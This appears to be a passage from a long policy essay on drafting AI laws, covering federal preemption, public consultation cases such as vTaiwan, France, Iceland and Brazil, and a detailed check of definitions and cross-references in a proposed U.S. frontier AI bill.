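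His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to slaughterhouses, because otherwise a state could impose any rule on them by framing it as a rule about sales. By the same reasoning, a state could not save a rule on training AI models by describing it as a rule on releasing them.

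The draft's definition of "development" adds to the reach. It covers everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. The draft exempted generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities", but Bullock thinks that a law would still fall if a company could realistically comply only by changing how it develops a model. He sorts the state laws roughly like this:

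- Certain to be the target: the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.
- Almost certain to fall: Texas's AI law, which among other things bans developing a system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material; California's law on disclosing training data; Colorado's SB 26-189; and some of California's automated-decision regulations.
- Uncertain: state laws on children's chatbots, such as Idaho's, which regulate operators but may require changes in training.

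Bullock seems too confident about Colorado. The part of SB 26-189 that makes developers describe their training data and known limitations could well be displaced, since the frontier laws also consist largely of duties to publish information. But requiring a landlord to tell an applicant why it rejected her doesn't regulate anyone's training, and a bank can offer human review without changing the model. A court might strike out the developer's duties and keep the rest. Two informed readers can disagree about a whole statute, which is good evidence for his larger point that nobody could say what the clause would displace. He would have accepted a clause that displaced only state rules on the subjects the federal law covered.

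The July text of the FRONTIER Act came close to that. It displaced only the kinds of state duty it named, so it probably would not have displaced Colorado's law, and a state legislator could tell from the text which bills were still worth writing.

The broadest version came in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". It defined the last of these as computation that issues a simplified output, such as a score, to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Colorado later used almost the same words in a law that regulates such systems. A broad reading of "materially influence" would have blocked more state protections under the federal bill, but it creates more of them under Colorado's law.

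Bullock writes that the moratorium would have replaced the laws it displaced with "essentially nothing". EPIC counts 40 state attorneys general, including Weiser, and hundreds of legislators among its opponents, while Governor Polis supported it. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The vote was more about policy and politics than wording, though the wording was so broad that almost every interest group had something to lose.

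### A ban on one kind of output

The European Union took a much narrower approach to "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of somebody into a fake nude. A ban on them began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the EU added it to the AI Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. That law also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

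Those postponed duties are the EU's nearest equivalent to Colorado's law, and they have a similar difficulty. A system in a sensitive field can avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The amendment that delayed these duties also added a rule that doesn't depend on measuring influence, since an investigator can look at an image and see what the software made.

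Even this kind of ban has to distinguish apps built to undress people from general image generators that somebody can misuse. A ban on any system able to produce such pictures would cover most image generators. A ban that depends on the developer's intention, as the Texas law does, may miss a company that knows about the misuse and does nothing. A drafter could close that gap by also covering general tools whose makers take no reasonable steps to prevent misuse, but this would bring back a vague word, "reasonable".

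The ban was also easier to agree on than Colorado's law, because hardly anyone defends nudification apps, while employers, banks and landlords have ordinary reasons to use scoring software. Some of the ban's clarity comes from that agreement rather than from skilled drafting. A legislature can copy the method where it can name the bad result in advance, as with fake nudes or a chatbot that poses as a doctor. The method doesn't work for hiring or lending, where the same software and score may lead to a fair decision about one applicant and an unfair one about the next.

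## Drafting with the public

Legislators, lawyers and lobbyists wrote most of the definitions in American AI bills. Some governments have asked ordinary citizens to take part in lawmaking, online or in assemblies. They usually do this to make a law more legitimate, but it can also affect the wording. Sceptics expect amateurs to produce vague or contradictory text, while supporters expect many readers to notice mistakes that a drafter missed.

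Both expectations depend on what a government asks people to do. Citizens can set a law's aims, choose between options that officials have prepared, or write or correct clauses. For the invented companion-chatbot bill, they might say that teenagers shouldn't come to depend on a chatbot, vote on whether free chatbots should be covered, or point out that section 2 has no paragraph (k). People who only discuss aims never see the clauses, so they can't break a cross-reference or find a broken one.

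| Case | What the public did | Time taken | What became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Uber, 2015 | Set aims | Four weeks of online voting, then a public meeting | Taxi rules in 2016 that broadly followed the agreed points |
| Taiwan, online alcohol sales, 2016 | Proposed rules and voted on them | Under two months, to a draft bill | Nothing |
| Taiwan, AI and false information, 2024 | Rated prepared options | One afternoon | Similar duties in a fraud law four months later |
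| Belgium, AI, 2024 | Set aims | Three weekends | Nothing |
| France, climate, 2019–20 | Set aims, then worked on clauses with lawyers | Nearly nine months | Parts of a 2021 law, many of them weakened |
| Iceland, constitution, 2010–13 | Set aims, then commented while an appointed council wrote | Four months for the text | Nothing |
| Brazil, internet law, 2009–14 | Set aims, then corrected clauses | Seven months, followed by nearly four years in government and Congress | Much of the text, with changes by Congress |
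| United States, frontier AI, 2026 | Commented on a published draft | Seven weeks | Nothing yet |

### How vTaiwan and Polis work

Taiwan's vTaiwan is the best-known online system for consulting the public. In 2014 protesters occupied government buildings for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China, and the government afterwards invited activists to build a consultation platform. A community of volunteer programmers called g0v launched it in 2015.

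In the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance*, a vTaiwan contributor describes four stages of a consultation. First, the organisers choose an issue and identify who has a stake in it. Second, they collect opinions from anyone who wants to give one and look for where people agree or disagree most. Third, the people most affected discuss the disputed points. Fourth, the organisers turn any consensus into a report or draft regulations. Most participants take part only in the second stage, when there is usually no legal text to read.

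Polis, an online survey tool, collects the opinions. Each person sees short statements, one at a time, and votes to agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add statements but can't reply to them. Audrey Tang, an activist who became Taiwan's digital minister, says in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) that trolls lose much of their motivation when they can't reply.

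Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, using 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. If there are 200 statements, each person's votes are a point in a 200-dimensional space. Polis uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the two directions in which the points differ most, and draws a flat map from them on which people who voted alike appear close together. A clustering algorithm then groups the people on the map using only their votes, without information such as who drives a taxi.

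Later versions of Polis also score each statement for agreement across groups. For each group, the software adds one to the number who agreed and two to the number who voted, then divides the first figure by the second. It then multiplies the results for all the groups. The added one and two keep a statement with only a couple of votes from getting a perfect score. Suppose 100 people like Uber, 200 don't, and everyone votes. If 5 people in the first group and 180 in the second agree that the government should ban Uber, the statement has the support of 62% of everyone but scores only 6/102 × 181/202, or about 0.05. If 90 and 170 agree that private cars carrying passengers should be registered, that statement scores 91/102 × 171/202, or about 0.76. An ordinary poll would report a majority for both statements.

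The score rewards statements that opposing groups can both accept, and one way to write such a statement is to make it vague. Legislators do the same when they choose a word like "reasonable" because neither side will vote for a precise one.

### The Uber consultation

In the summer of 2015, vTaiwan ran a four-week Polis survey on how to regulate Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. The survey had 3,000 participants, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Their points of agreement helped set the agenda for a live-streamed public meeting on 27 August.

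Within days voters had split into two groups, and the one opposed to Uber was about twice as large. As people looked for statements that would win votes on both sides, they turned to subjects such as safety and insurance. They ended with seven statements that almost everyone supported, MIT Technology Review reports. One was that private passenger vehicles should be registered, and another was that drivers should be allowed to work for several fleets and platforms. Tang took the statements into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted rules along the same lines. The main change, in 2016, was a new category of taxi that passengers book through an app.

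The agreement had limits. In Uber's own analysis of the consultation, 81% of people who had used the service accepted a statement about its safety, but only 34% of those who hadn't did. *Sorting a Public?*, which studied the voting data, cautions that the algorithm's influence is hard to separate from that of the website's design, the users' behaviour and the issue itself. Some of the consensus may therefore have come from the way Polis chose and displayed statements.

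One of the seven statements was that the government should set up "a fair regulatory regime". A taxi driver and an Uber executive could both vote for that while disagreeing about every rule in it. Drafters found it hard to distinguish a taxi from a hired car with a driver. Uber suspended its service in 2017 after the legislature raised the fines for unlicensed transport, then returned using rental cars with drivers. In 2019 the transport ministry wrote a rule requiring such cars to be hired by the hour or the day. The consultation had settled the aims in weeks, but the government was still working on the definition four years later.

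### Results that bind nobody

The Taiwanese government doesn't have to follow a vTaiwan result. Jason Hsu, an activist turned legislator who helped to create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". In March 2016 about 450 people used the platform to work out rules for selling alcohol online, which officials, merchants and social groups had been arguing about for years. They agreed that only a few online platforms should sell it, and that buyers should pay by credit card and collect their orders from convenience stores. By late April the government had put these rules into a bill. A new president took office the next month and withdrew all pending bills, and this one never returned.

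Beth Noveck, who directs the Governance Lab at New York University, is also disappointed. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, she quotes Hsu as saying that the platform had not been used for any major decision since 2018 and that legislators don't take it seriously. She adds that Madrid's platform had received 28,000 proposals from residents since 2015, and one became policy.

Supporters have sometimes overstated vTaiwan's influence. Its website claimed 26 cases by August 2018, with 80% leading to "decisive government action". Noveck instead counts 26 pieces of national legislation, although the alcohol bill never became law. Both she and MIT Technology Review report about 200,000 participants, but People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* gives 200,000 as the size of the mailing list in 2020. The number of people who voted or commented could be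 much lower.

There is good reason not to bind the government, however, because the participants choose themselves, and a few thousand of them shouldn't be able to overrule an elected legislature. A duty to reply is a reasonable compromise. On Join, a separate government petition platform, an agency that agrees to take part must give a point-by-point answer to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures. Having to reply also helps drafters, because officials who must explain their objections to a proposal may find that the objections are wrong.

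### Asking the public about AI

vTaiwan stopped its activities after 2019, when members left, the pandemic began and the government turned to other ways of consulting the public. Volunteers relaunched it in 2023. That year it joined Chatham House, a British think tank, in one of ten teams that OpenAI paid $100,000 each to test ways for the public to influence AI.

*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports the results from over 1,000 participants in three groups: 528 from around the world, 327 young people and 212 in Taiwan. The international group was far from a random sample, since about half lived in the United Kingdom and about half worked in or around AI. Unlike vTaiwan's earlier work, the project had no legislature or ministry waiting for the result.

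| Question | Statements | At least 70% agreed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should the priorities for governing AI be? | 389 | 307 | 79% |
| How should AI handle conflicts between human rights and local law or culture? (Taiwan) | 75 | 43 | 57% |
| How should AI vary between regions and cultures? (young people) | 51 | 2 | 4% |

People agreed much less once the questions became narrower. Different people answered each question, so the drop isn't a clean measurement, and conflicts over rights and culture may simply be more divisive than general priorities. But Devine and colleagues note that other projects have found the same pattern. This matters for drafters because definitions raise very narrow questions. Even if people agree that AI should be safe, drafters still won't know whether the public would count a model that leaves its test environment for an hour as a "loss of control".

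Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs ran its own consultations, called Alignment Assemblies, in the same period. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, from May 2023 and hoped to give policymakers useful information while the cabinet was drafting a general law on AI, according to the ministry's *Alignment Assemblies*. One concern in the ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* was whether workers or their employers would benefit from the labour that AI saves. That question is useful to a legislature, but it doesn't help anyone draft a clause.

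### An afternoon in March 2024

Tang often presents one of the ministry's assemblies as the origin of Taiwan's law against online fraud. According to Tang, the assembly met in March 2024, the government asked technology companies in April whether the assembly's ideas were workable, and the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in July. Tang also says that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94% within a year of the law taking effect.

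The assembly met on 23 March. Its official subject, how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", was broader than fraud. Stanford University helped to run it, according to its Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. The government had sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people and received 1,760 usable replies. The organisers picked a group from these respondents that matched the population by sex, age and region. Of the 447 people who attended, more than 85% had a degree. They rated a set of prepared proposals before and after reading a briefing, talking in groups of about ten and putting questions to experts.

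*「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that support for large fines on platforms that misuse AI was 85.5% after the assembly, down 4.4 percentage points. Support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell by 27.5 points, to 55.6%. Unfortunately, the ministry doesn't explain this drop, though an afternoon's discussion had evidently shown many people a problem with a proposal that sounded attractive when stated in one sentence.

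The cabinet approved the fraud bill on 9 May, 47 days after the assembly. The bill included prison terms for severe fraud, and the wider package gave the police more surveillance powers and made foreign platforms register and appoint a legal representative (Taipei Times, 2024). Officials had probably begun work on such a broad bill before March, and the ministry writes only that the assembly's findings "correspond to" the draft. The assembly could still plausibly have had some influence. Its groups had asked how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies, and requiring a local representative is one way to do that. Nearly 90% of participants wanted labels on AI-generated content, and the law requires advertisers to disclose deepfakes of people.

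If the 94% fall is right, it is good evidence that the law worked but weak evidence that the assembly helped, since officials could have written the same duties without the assembly.

The assembly also left the main definition open. Its members discussed "large platforms", but nobody asked them to say how large a platform had to be. The statute left that to the ministry, which published criteria for advertising platforms "of a certain scale" on 16 September, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms* (2024). The law had taken effect almost seven weeks earlier.

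vTaiwan, now run by volunteers without government support, held its own event on the law in December 2024, because its members thought legislators had neglected human rights in the rush to stop fraud. About 50 people usually attend such events. The volunteers then put a proposal on Join, and it gathered enough signatures to require a meeting with officials, planned for October 2025. In December 2025 the legislature amended the act mostly in the other direction. Prosecutors and courts can now have suspicious accounts flagged and transactions suspended, and the threshold for "high-value fraud" fell from NT$5 million to NT$1 million, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

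The event also showed how software can distort a word's meaning. The volunteers used AI to remove offensive wording from participants' comments. One Mandarin word in the comments can mean either an ordinary driver or someone who withdraws cash for a fraud gang. The AI changed it to "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused other participants, according to People Powered.

### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

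vTaiwan also chose the AI Basic Act, Taiwan's general law on AI, as a topic for 2024, according to a list by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan*. Its effect on the wording was small at most. The volunteers presented findings from an event on AI to the National Human Rights Commission in March 2025. One of them told People Powered that some of this feedback appeared in the commission's recommendations on the draft. So any influence passed through an advisory body before it reached the legislature.

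The draft was eight months old by then. According to Digital Policy Alert, Taiwan's science council published it on 15 July 2024 and accepted comments until 13 September. Both the draft and the act that the legislature passed on 23 December 2025 set out seven principles. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* credits consultations with industry, government and academics, followed by public hearings, and does not mention vTaiwan.

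According to IAPP, the definition of AI in Taiwan's AI Basic Act closely follows the EU's, and both refer to predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. But in the translation in *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* (Mok and Chu, 2026), a system works "via machine learning and algorithms", which could be read as excluding software whose rules a person wrote by hand. The Chinese text would settle this. The wording matters little for now because the act sets no penalties, but it would matter if a later law with penalties used the same definition. Mok and Chu also find it unclear what role civil society will have in making the detailed policies that follow, when most of the definitions will be written.

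### Citizens' assemblies and their lawyers

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lottery that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. In October 2019, France convened one of 150 people to decide how the country could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations. A committee of legal experts helped the members write their proposals in statutory language. After seven sessions, the assembly finished in June 2020 with 149 proposals, and Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends.

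The rest went through ministries and parliament, and in August 2021 France enacted a climate law based partly on them. The environmental news site Reporterre counted about 10% of the proposals as adopted unchanged, but the government gave a much higher figure because it counted measures it had modified. In February 2021 the members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

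Legal help didn't prevent arguments over wording. The members wanted the constitution to say that the republic "guarantees" the preservation of the environment. France's highest administrative court warned that the verb would create something close to a duty to achieve results, and the Senate refused to accept it. Both chambers had to agree on the same text, so the government gave up in July 2021. The members had also proposed a crime of ecocide, which depended on whether an action helped push the world past its "planetary boundaries", a scientific idea about the safe limits of the earth's systems. The government thought this too imprecise for a criminal law and wrote a narrower offence.

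Numerical limits were easier to carry over into the law, and easier to weaken. The assembly wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours, and the law set the limit at two and a half hours. Both versions were clearly worded, so everyone could see exactly what parliament had changed, and the disagreement was about policy.

Belgium held an assembly on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty people chosen by lottery met over three weekends between February and April and wrote messages to European leaders about the future of AI. The assembly met too late to affect the EU AI Act, because negotiators had settled the act's content in December 2023 and the European Parliament approved it in March, before the last weekend. Its members were setting aims for later policy, which may have been sensible given how far the act had advanced. An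 assembly meant to influence a definition has to start before negotiators agree on one.

### Iceland's constitution

People who think the public can't draft usually cite Iceland's attempt at a new constitution. After the 2008 banking collapse, the parliament, the Althingi, started a review of the 1944 constitution. About 950 people, most of them chosen at random, discussed the aims of a new one for a day in November 2010. Voters then elected 25 people to write it. The Supreme Court annulled the election over procedural faults, so the Althingi appointed nearly all the winners to a Constitutional Council instead.

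The council began work in April 2011 and delivered a complete constitution at the end of July. It published drafts as it worked and received some 3,600 comments online. Katrín Oddsdóttir, a lawyer on the council, said the public's input had made the work much better, according to the Deccan Herald. In a non-binding referendum in October 2012, most voters supported using the draft as the basis for a new constitution.

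The Althingi then asked the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises European states, for an opinion. In *Iceland* (2013), the Commission praised the involvement of citizens but found many provisions "too vague and broad" and predicted serious difficulty in interpreting them. It also warned that the rules on parliament, government, president and referendums were complicated and inconsistent enough to risk political deadlock.

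The Venice Commission's *Draft Opinion on the Draft New Constitution of Iceland* (2013) gives examples that would be familiar to anyone who has read an AI bill:

- The English text often uses "government" to mean all public authorities, including parliament and the courts, and not only the cabinet.
- One chapter mixes traditional freedoms, social rights such as health care, and duties owed to society as a whole. A citizen can't tell which of them a court would enforce.
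- Private persons must respect the listed rights "as applicable", which doesn't settle whether one person can sue another directly under the constitution.

The experts' criticism is limited because they worked from a translation, had only excerpts of the explanatory notes, and said they had too little time for a thorough study.

Lawyers had already found at least one mistake, in the council's clause on citizenship for people with an Icelandic parent, which was too broad. Before the bill went to the Althingi, the clause was reworded to give "only the scope that appears to have been intended", according to notes published by the Althingi. Legal review is meant to catch this kind of error. The council's chair, Salvör Nordal, said that the Venice Commission's criticism had to be taken seriously and that the council itself had recommended a complete review of the bill, Democracy International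 reported.

The bill failed to pass in 2013, and no later parliament has adopted it. By 2020 a cross-party committee was revising the old constitution in sections, which dismayed activists who wanted the 2011 text (Ćirić, 2020, *Council of Europe reviews Iceland's draft constitutional amendments*). Political opposition was probably the main reason the bill failed. Its vague wording gave opponents a respectable argument, but they would also have disliked a precise version.

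### Brazil's internet law

Brazil's Marco Civil da Internet, which sets out the rights and duties of internet users and companies, became law after two rounds of public consultation. The Ministry of Justice and a law school in Rio de Janeiro opened the first round online in October 2009, and for about seven weeks asked only about principles, such as privacy and freedom of expression. The ministry's lawyers then wrote a draft, and from April to May 2010 the public could comment on it article by article. The two rounds drew more than 2,000 contributions.

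The comments led the ministry to change at least one important clause. The first draft would have made a website liable if it ignored a private complaint about something a user had posted. Commenters objected that websites would delete lawful posts to protect themselves. The ministry rewrote the clause so that, in general, a site became liable only if it disobeyed a court order. The dispute was more about policy than drafting, but the objectors had worked out from the exact wording how companies would respond, which they could not have done from a general principle of free expression.

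Congress received the bill in August 2011 and delayed it for more than two years while telephone companies and other interests fought over it. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 gave it new urgency, and President Dilma Rousseff signed it in April 2014. By then legislators had made their own changes, including a requirement that many online services keep users' access records for six months. The clause on court orders survived until June 2025, when Brazil's Supreme Court held it partly unconstitutional and expanded the kinds of content for which platforms can be liable after a private complaint. The consultation had produced a precise rule, but the judges thought the rule itself protected people too little.

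### Seven weeks of comment in Congress

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors sought public input in a more ordinary way, inviting suggestions by email on their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft ran to 269 pages and covered subjects from whistleblowers to cybersecurity. Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced only its core, as the FRONTIER Act.

Readers found some mistakes that a proofreader might have caught and others that would have needed more thought. The draft raised the general maximum fine for wire fraud to $2 million but set a maximum of $1 million for wire fraud committed with AI, so a criminal who used AI would have faced a lower maximum. The sponsors dropped that whole part of the draft from the July bill. They also closed the revenue gap and restored two elements of the state laws that the Future of Privacy Forum had found missing. Under the July bill, developers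 would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the draft.

The sponsors credit stakeholder feedback, and the changes fit that account. Connecting a particular comment with a particular change is much harder. One critic's detailed post about the revenue gap appeared two days before the new bill, probably too late to have prompted a rewrite of the whole test of company size. Someone may have raised the point privately weeks earlier, or the sponsors' staff may have noticed the gap themselves.

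After the comment period, the July bill still refers to lettered subsections that don't exist and doesn't define "loss of control". After the bill was introduced, critics asked for a definition of that phrase and for a power to lower the compute threshold. A second comment period on the definitions alone, even one of ten days, would have let them make these requests before introduction.

### Does public input make the drafting worse?

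Iceland is the strongest evidence that it does, but a group of 25 people, some of them lawyers, wrote its draft, rather than the public. They finished in four months and adopted it unanimously. Unanimity encourages drafters to choose words that nobody objects to, and the deadline left no time for the complete review they had recommended. The Venice experts also warned against rigid time limits, repeating advice they had given Hungary, where the governing party was writing a constitution with little outside help. Vague social rights are also common in constitutions written entirely by professionals.

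Professional drafters also make mechanical mistakes. Colorado's 2026 law has a circular definition and a wrong cross-reference, although a working group prepared it and the legislature's lawyers handled the text. No researcher seems to have compared error rates in bills with and without public participation, so the claim that participation lowers quality rests on a few famous cases.

Participation can still harm a draft, because every accepted suggestion is an edit, and edits break references. With 2,000 contributions, a drafter who pastes in the best sentences will end up with several words for the same thing. Brazil's ministry avoided this by keeping control of the text and treating comments as reasons to change it rather than as text to insert. In France, the legal committee did similar work for the assembly's members, though it couldn't make parliament accept the result.

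### Does it catch errors?

The public can find faulty clauses only when it has a draft to read. Brazil's commenters and the readers of the June draft had actual text, and both groups found real problems. vTaiwan's users and the members of Taiwan's 2024 assembly had no clauses in front of them, but they could point out a missing subject, such as enforcement against foreign companies. That can prevent under-inclusion if it happens early enough.

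The number of participants matters less than it seems to when the public is helping to find drafting mistakes. *Exploring Online Engagement in Public Policy Consultation*, which analyses a public wiki for planning the future of Melbourne and an American government forum, finds that a small number of participants contributed a disproportionate share of the ideas. That would be a serious defect in a process meant to represent the population, but it hardly matters for finding mistakes, because one person who reads all 22 definitions in a bill is more useful than a thousand who vote on whether AI should be safe. An open call is an easy way to find that person, whom the sponsor may never have heard of.

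The few readers who study a draft closely often have something to gain. A company's lawyers will read a definition more closely than anyone, report the errors that hurt their client and perhaps keep quiet about the errors that help. Brazil published the comments on its draft, so a reader who disagreed with a telephone company could answer it. Comments on the June draft went to a congressional email address, and outsiders can't tell whether a change began with a think tank, a worried engineer or a company that the old wording would have covered.

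## Checking a draft before the vote

A company's lawyers will check the clauses that affect their client. Somebody on the sponsor's side has to check everything else, preferably a person who didn't write the text, since authors tend to read what they meant. The mechanical checks should come first, because they are quick and a mistake found there can change the result of a later one:

1. Follow every cross-reference to the clause it cites, and read that clause.
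2. Trace each key term from the duty that uses it to its last definition.
3. Look for definitions that lead back to themselves.
4. Try the text on invented cases near the edge of its coverage.
5. Check every number, exponent and deadline.
6. Ask what would be left if a court struck out any one part.

The FRONTIER Act is a good bill to practise on. Trahan's office posted a 74-page text from the U.S. House of Representatives, stamped 10:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, the day before the bill was introduced.

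### Following the cross-references

The missing "subsection (l)" is one of ten places where a clause cites a numbered definition by letter. The citations use six letters, and each letter's position in the alphabet matches the number of the right definition. Whoever wrote the later clauses more likely worked from a lettered copy of the July list than from the June discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), which already numbered its definitions.

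Anyone who looks up these citations will notice the problem at once. Three other references are harder to catch because they lead to a real clause that is probably the wrong one:

- Section 3(f)(2) tells the Under Secretary to consider how a new threshold would affect entities "subject to sections 5 and 6". Section 6 is one sentence on how the tiers of duties add up. Most of the duties are in section 4.
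- Section 4(j)(3)(D) should stop a state from suing over a violation while a federal case about it is pending. But it describes the federal case as one brought "under subparagraph (A)", which covers only state cases. Read literally, the bar never applies, and a company could face both suits.
- Section 5(p)(2)(A) lists the subsections whose violation brings a fine. It includes (k), which lets state attorneys general ask for reports and which no company could violate. It leaves out (l), which requires companies to keep their assessment records for five years. A developer that shredded those records would break the law without risking a fine under this clause.

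A program that tested only whether each cited clause exists would pass all three. The second is easiest to find by comparison, because section 5 has an almost identical clause with the correct reference.

Some references name a thing instead of a clause. Section 4(d)(2) requires companies to publish "the summaries described in this subsection" in a machine-readable format, but the subsection describes a report, not summaries. Following a reference can also reveal a contradiction. Section 4(c) gives the Under Secretary a copy of the yearly audit report "redacted consistent with subsection (f)". But developers must publish the audit report, and subsection (f) requires them to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version of any publication they redact. The Under Secretary would therefore have a right to the full report under one subsection and a redacted one under another.

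### Tracing a term to its last definition

If a reader starts from a duty and looks up each defined word, then each defined word in that definition, the search should end in ordinary English. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report the theft of the weights of a "frontier model". The bill defines a frontier model as a kind of "foundation model", and a foundation model as a kind of "artificial intelligence model". For the meaning of "artificial intelligence model", it refers to the definitions section (15 U.S.C. 9401) of a 2020 statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. That section defines "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", but not "artificial intelligence model".

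A court would probably use the ordinary meaning of the phrase, so the gap is unlikely to invalidate the law. But it could instead apply the 2020 definition of "artificial intelligence", which is a machine-based *system*. A complete chatbot service, with its search tools and filters, might then count as a "model", and a developer could have to file a report on each new service built on the same weights. The drafters could have avoided the question by borrowing only the definition of "artificial intelligence" and adding one sentence to define "model".

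The word "assessment" causes more trouble. The bill defines it as a licensed verification organisation's review of a very large frontier developer's precautions. But it also uses the word for the risk assessments that any developer describes when it releases a model, for the ones that large developers summarise for the government every three months, and for an auditor's view of a company's internal controls.

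Suppose a start-up in the middle tier, large but not very large, already sells access to a model and decides to publish its weights. It must publish a new report if the release includes a "substantial modification". The definition of that term gives releasing weights as an example, but only where the change "necessitates" an "assessment of catastrophic risk", and only very large developers have assessments in the defined sense. Read literally, the definition means the start-up could never make a substantial modification, so it would owe no new report for one of the riskiest decisions it can take.

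A judge would probably reject that reading, because the clauses that expect smaller developers to have assessments would then make no sense. Colorado's law makes rejecting it easier, since its definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires". The FRONTIER Act's definitions apply "In this Act", without that exception. The Under Secretary could also help by regulation, because section 3(d) requires criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. The simplest fix is to call the licensed review an "IVO assessment", using the bill's own abbreviation for the verifiers, and let "assessment" keep its ordinary meaning.

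### Drawing the definitions as a graph

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and their co-authors at the ACLU and Brown do this tracing with a diagram. Each defined term is a point, and an arrow runs from one term to another whenever the first term's definition uses the second. The circular definitions in the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 form a loop from "process" to "personal data" to "de-identified data" and back to "process". The drafters could break the loop by taking "personal data" out of the definition of "process" and naming the kind of data in each clause that regulates processing.

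The graph of the Fair Credit Reporting Act has a shorter loop, with one arrow from "consumer report" to "consumer reporting agency" and one back. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau acknowledged the circularity when it considered whether the law covers data brokers. A program would treat the two loops much alike, so a person has to judge that a whole industry had a reason to exploit one of them.

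The number of arrows pointing to a term shows how many other definitions use it. The American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 bill in Congress, defines 60 terms. "Individual" appears in 36 of the other 59 definitions, and "covered data" in 26. The definition of "individual" is a single line that limits it to people living in the United States, and editing that line would change more than half of the bill's other definitions. Arrows pointing away from a term show how much it depends on others. "Sensitive covered data" uses 18 other terms, the most in the bill, so a reader has to look up many other definitions to understand it.

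A term with no outgoing arrows may be clear or underspecified. "State" has none in the privacy bill, and its definition lists the states and territories. "Clear and conspicuous" also has none, but the ACLU and Brown team cite research that found AI laws don't always define such notices clearly.

The FRONTIER Act defines 22 terms, few enough to graph by hand. If related forms such as "deployment" count as uses of "deploy", "frontier model" appears in seven other definitions and "catastrophic risk" in six. Ten of the terms are part of at least one loop of definitions. "Frontier model" and "substantial modification" are defined using each other, and a longer loop runs from "frontier model" through "substantial modification", "assessment", "very large frontier developer" and "frontier developer" back to "frontier model".

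Every one of these loops includes the arrow from "frontier model" to "substantial modification". That arrow comes from the sentence on counting training operations, which includes computing for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification". But the definition of "substantial modification" concerns changes in how a model is *deployed*, such as a new feature, and these may use almost no computing power. The drafters evidently meant further training. Writing "or other further training" in that sentence would remove all the loops and make the counting rule clearer.

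### Inventing cases near the edge

For each definition, the checker next invents a case the sponsor would want the law to cover, one the sponsor would want to leave out, and one that could go either way. It helps to ask the sponsor how the law should treat each case before anyone reads the text, because people who have just read a definition tend to find reasons why its result was what they wanted.

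| Invented case | What the July sponsors presumably wanted | What the text gives |
|---|---|---|
| A technology giant directly owns a laboratory that has spent $12 billion in three years and sold nothing | The heaviest duties | Arguably only the lightest |
| A company offers a new model to ten million people as a "research preview" | A report by the day of release | Possibly no report |
| A company trains its chatbot further, so that it finds software flaws much better, and offers it as before | A new report | Unclear |
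| California goes on enforcing SB 53 | Federal law displaces it | Arguably it survives |

The first case concerns the definition of "affiliate". SB 53 covers companies that control, are controlled by, or share a controller with the developer, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The federal definition covers an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", and its two other branches also require an intermediary. Under that wording, a grandparent company would be an affiliate but a parent company would not. The drafters seem to have left out direct control when they shortened the usual formula.

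If the parent isn't an affiliate, its revenue doesn't count, and the laboratory stays in the lightest tier however much it has spent. The error also affects emergency orders. An order to suspend a model binds the developer's affiliates automatically, but it binds other people only if they know of the order and act together with the developer. A parent that owned the laboratory directly could argue that it was one of these other people. The government could reply that nobody would deliberately write a definition that covered only indirect control. It would probably win, but it might have to argue the point during an emergency.

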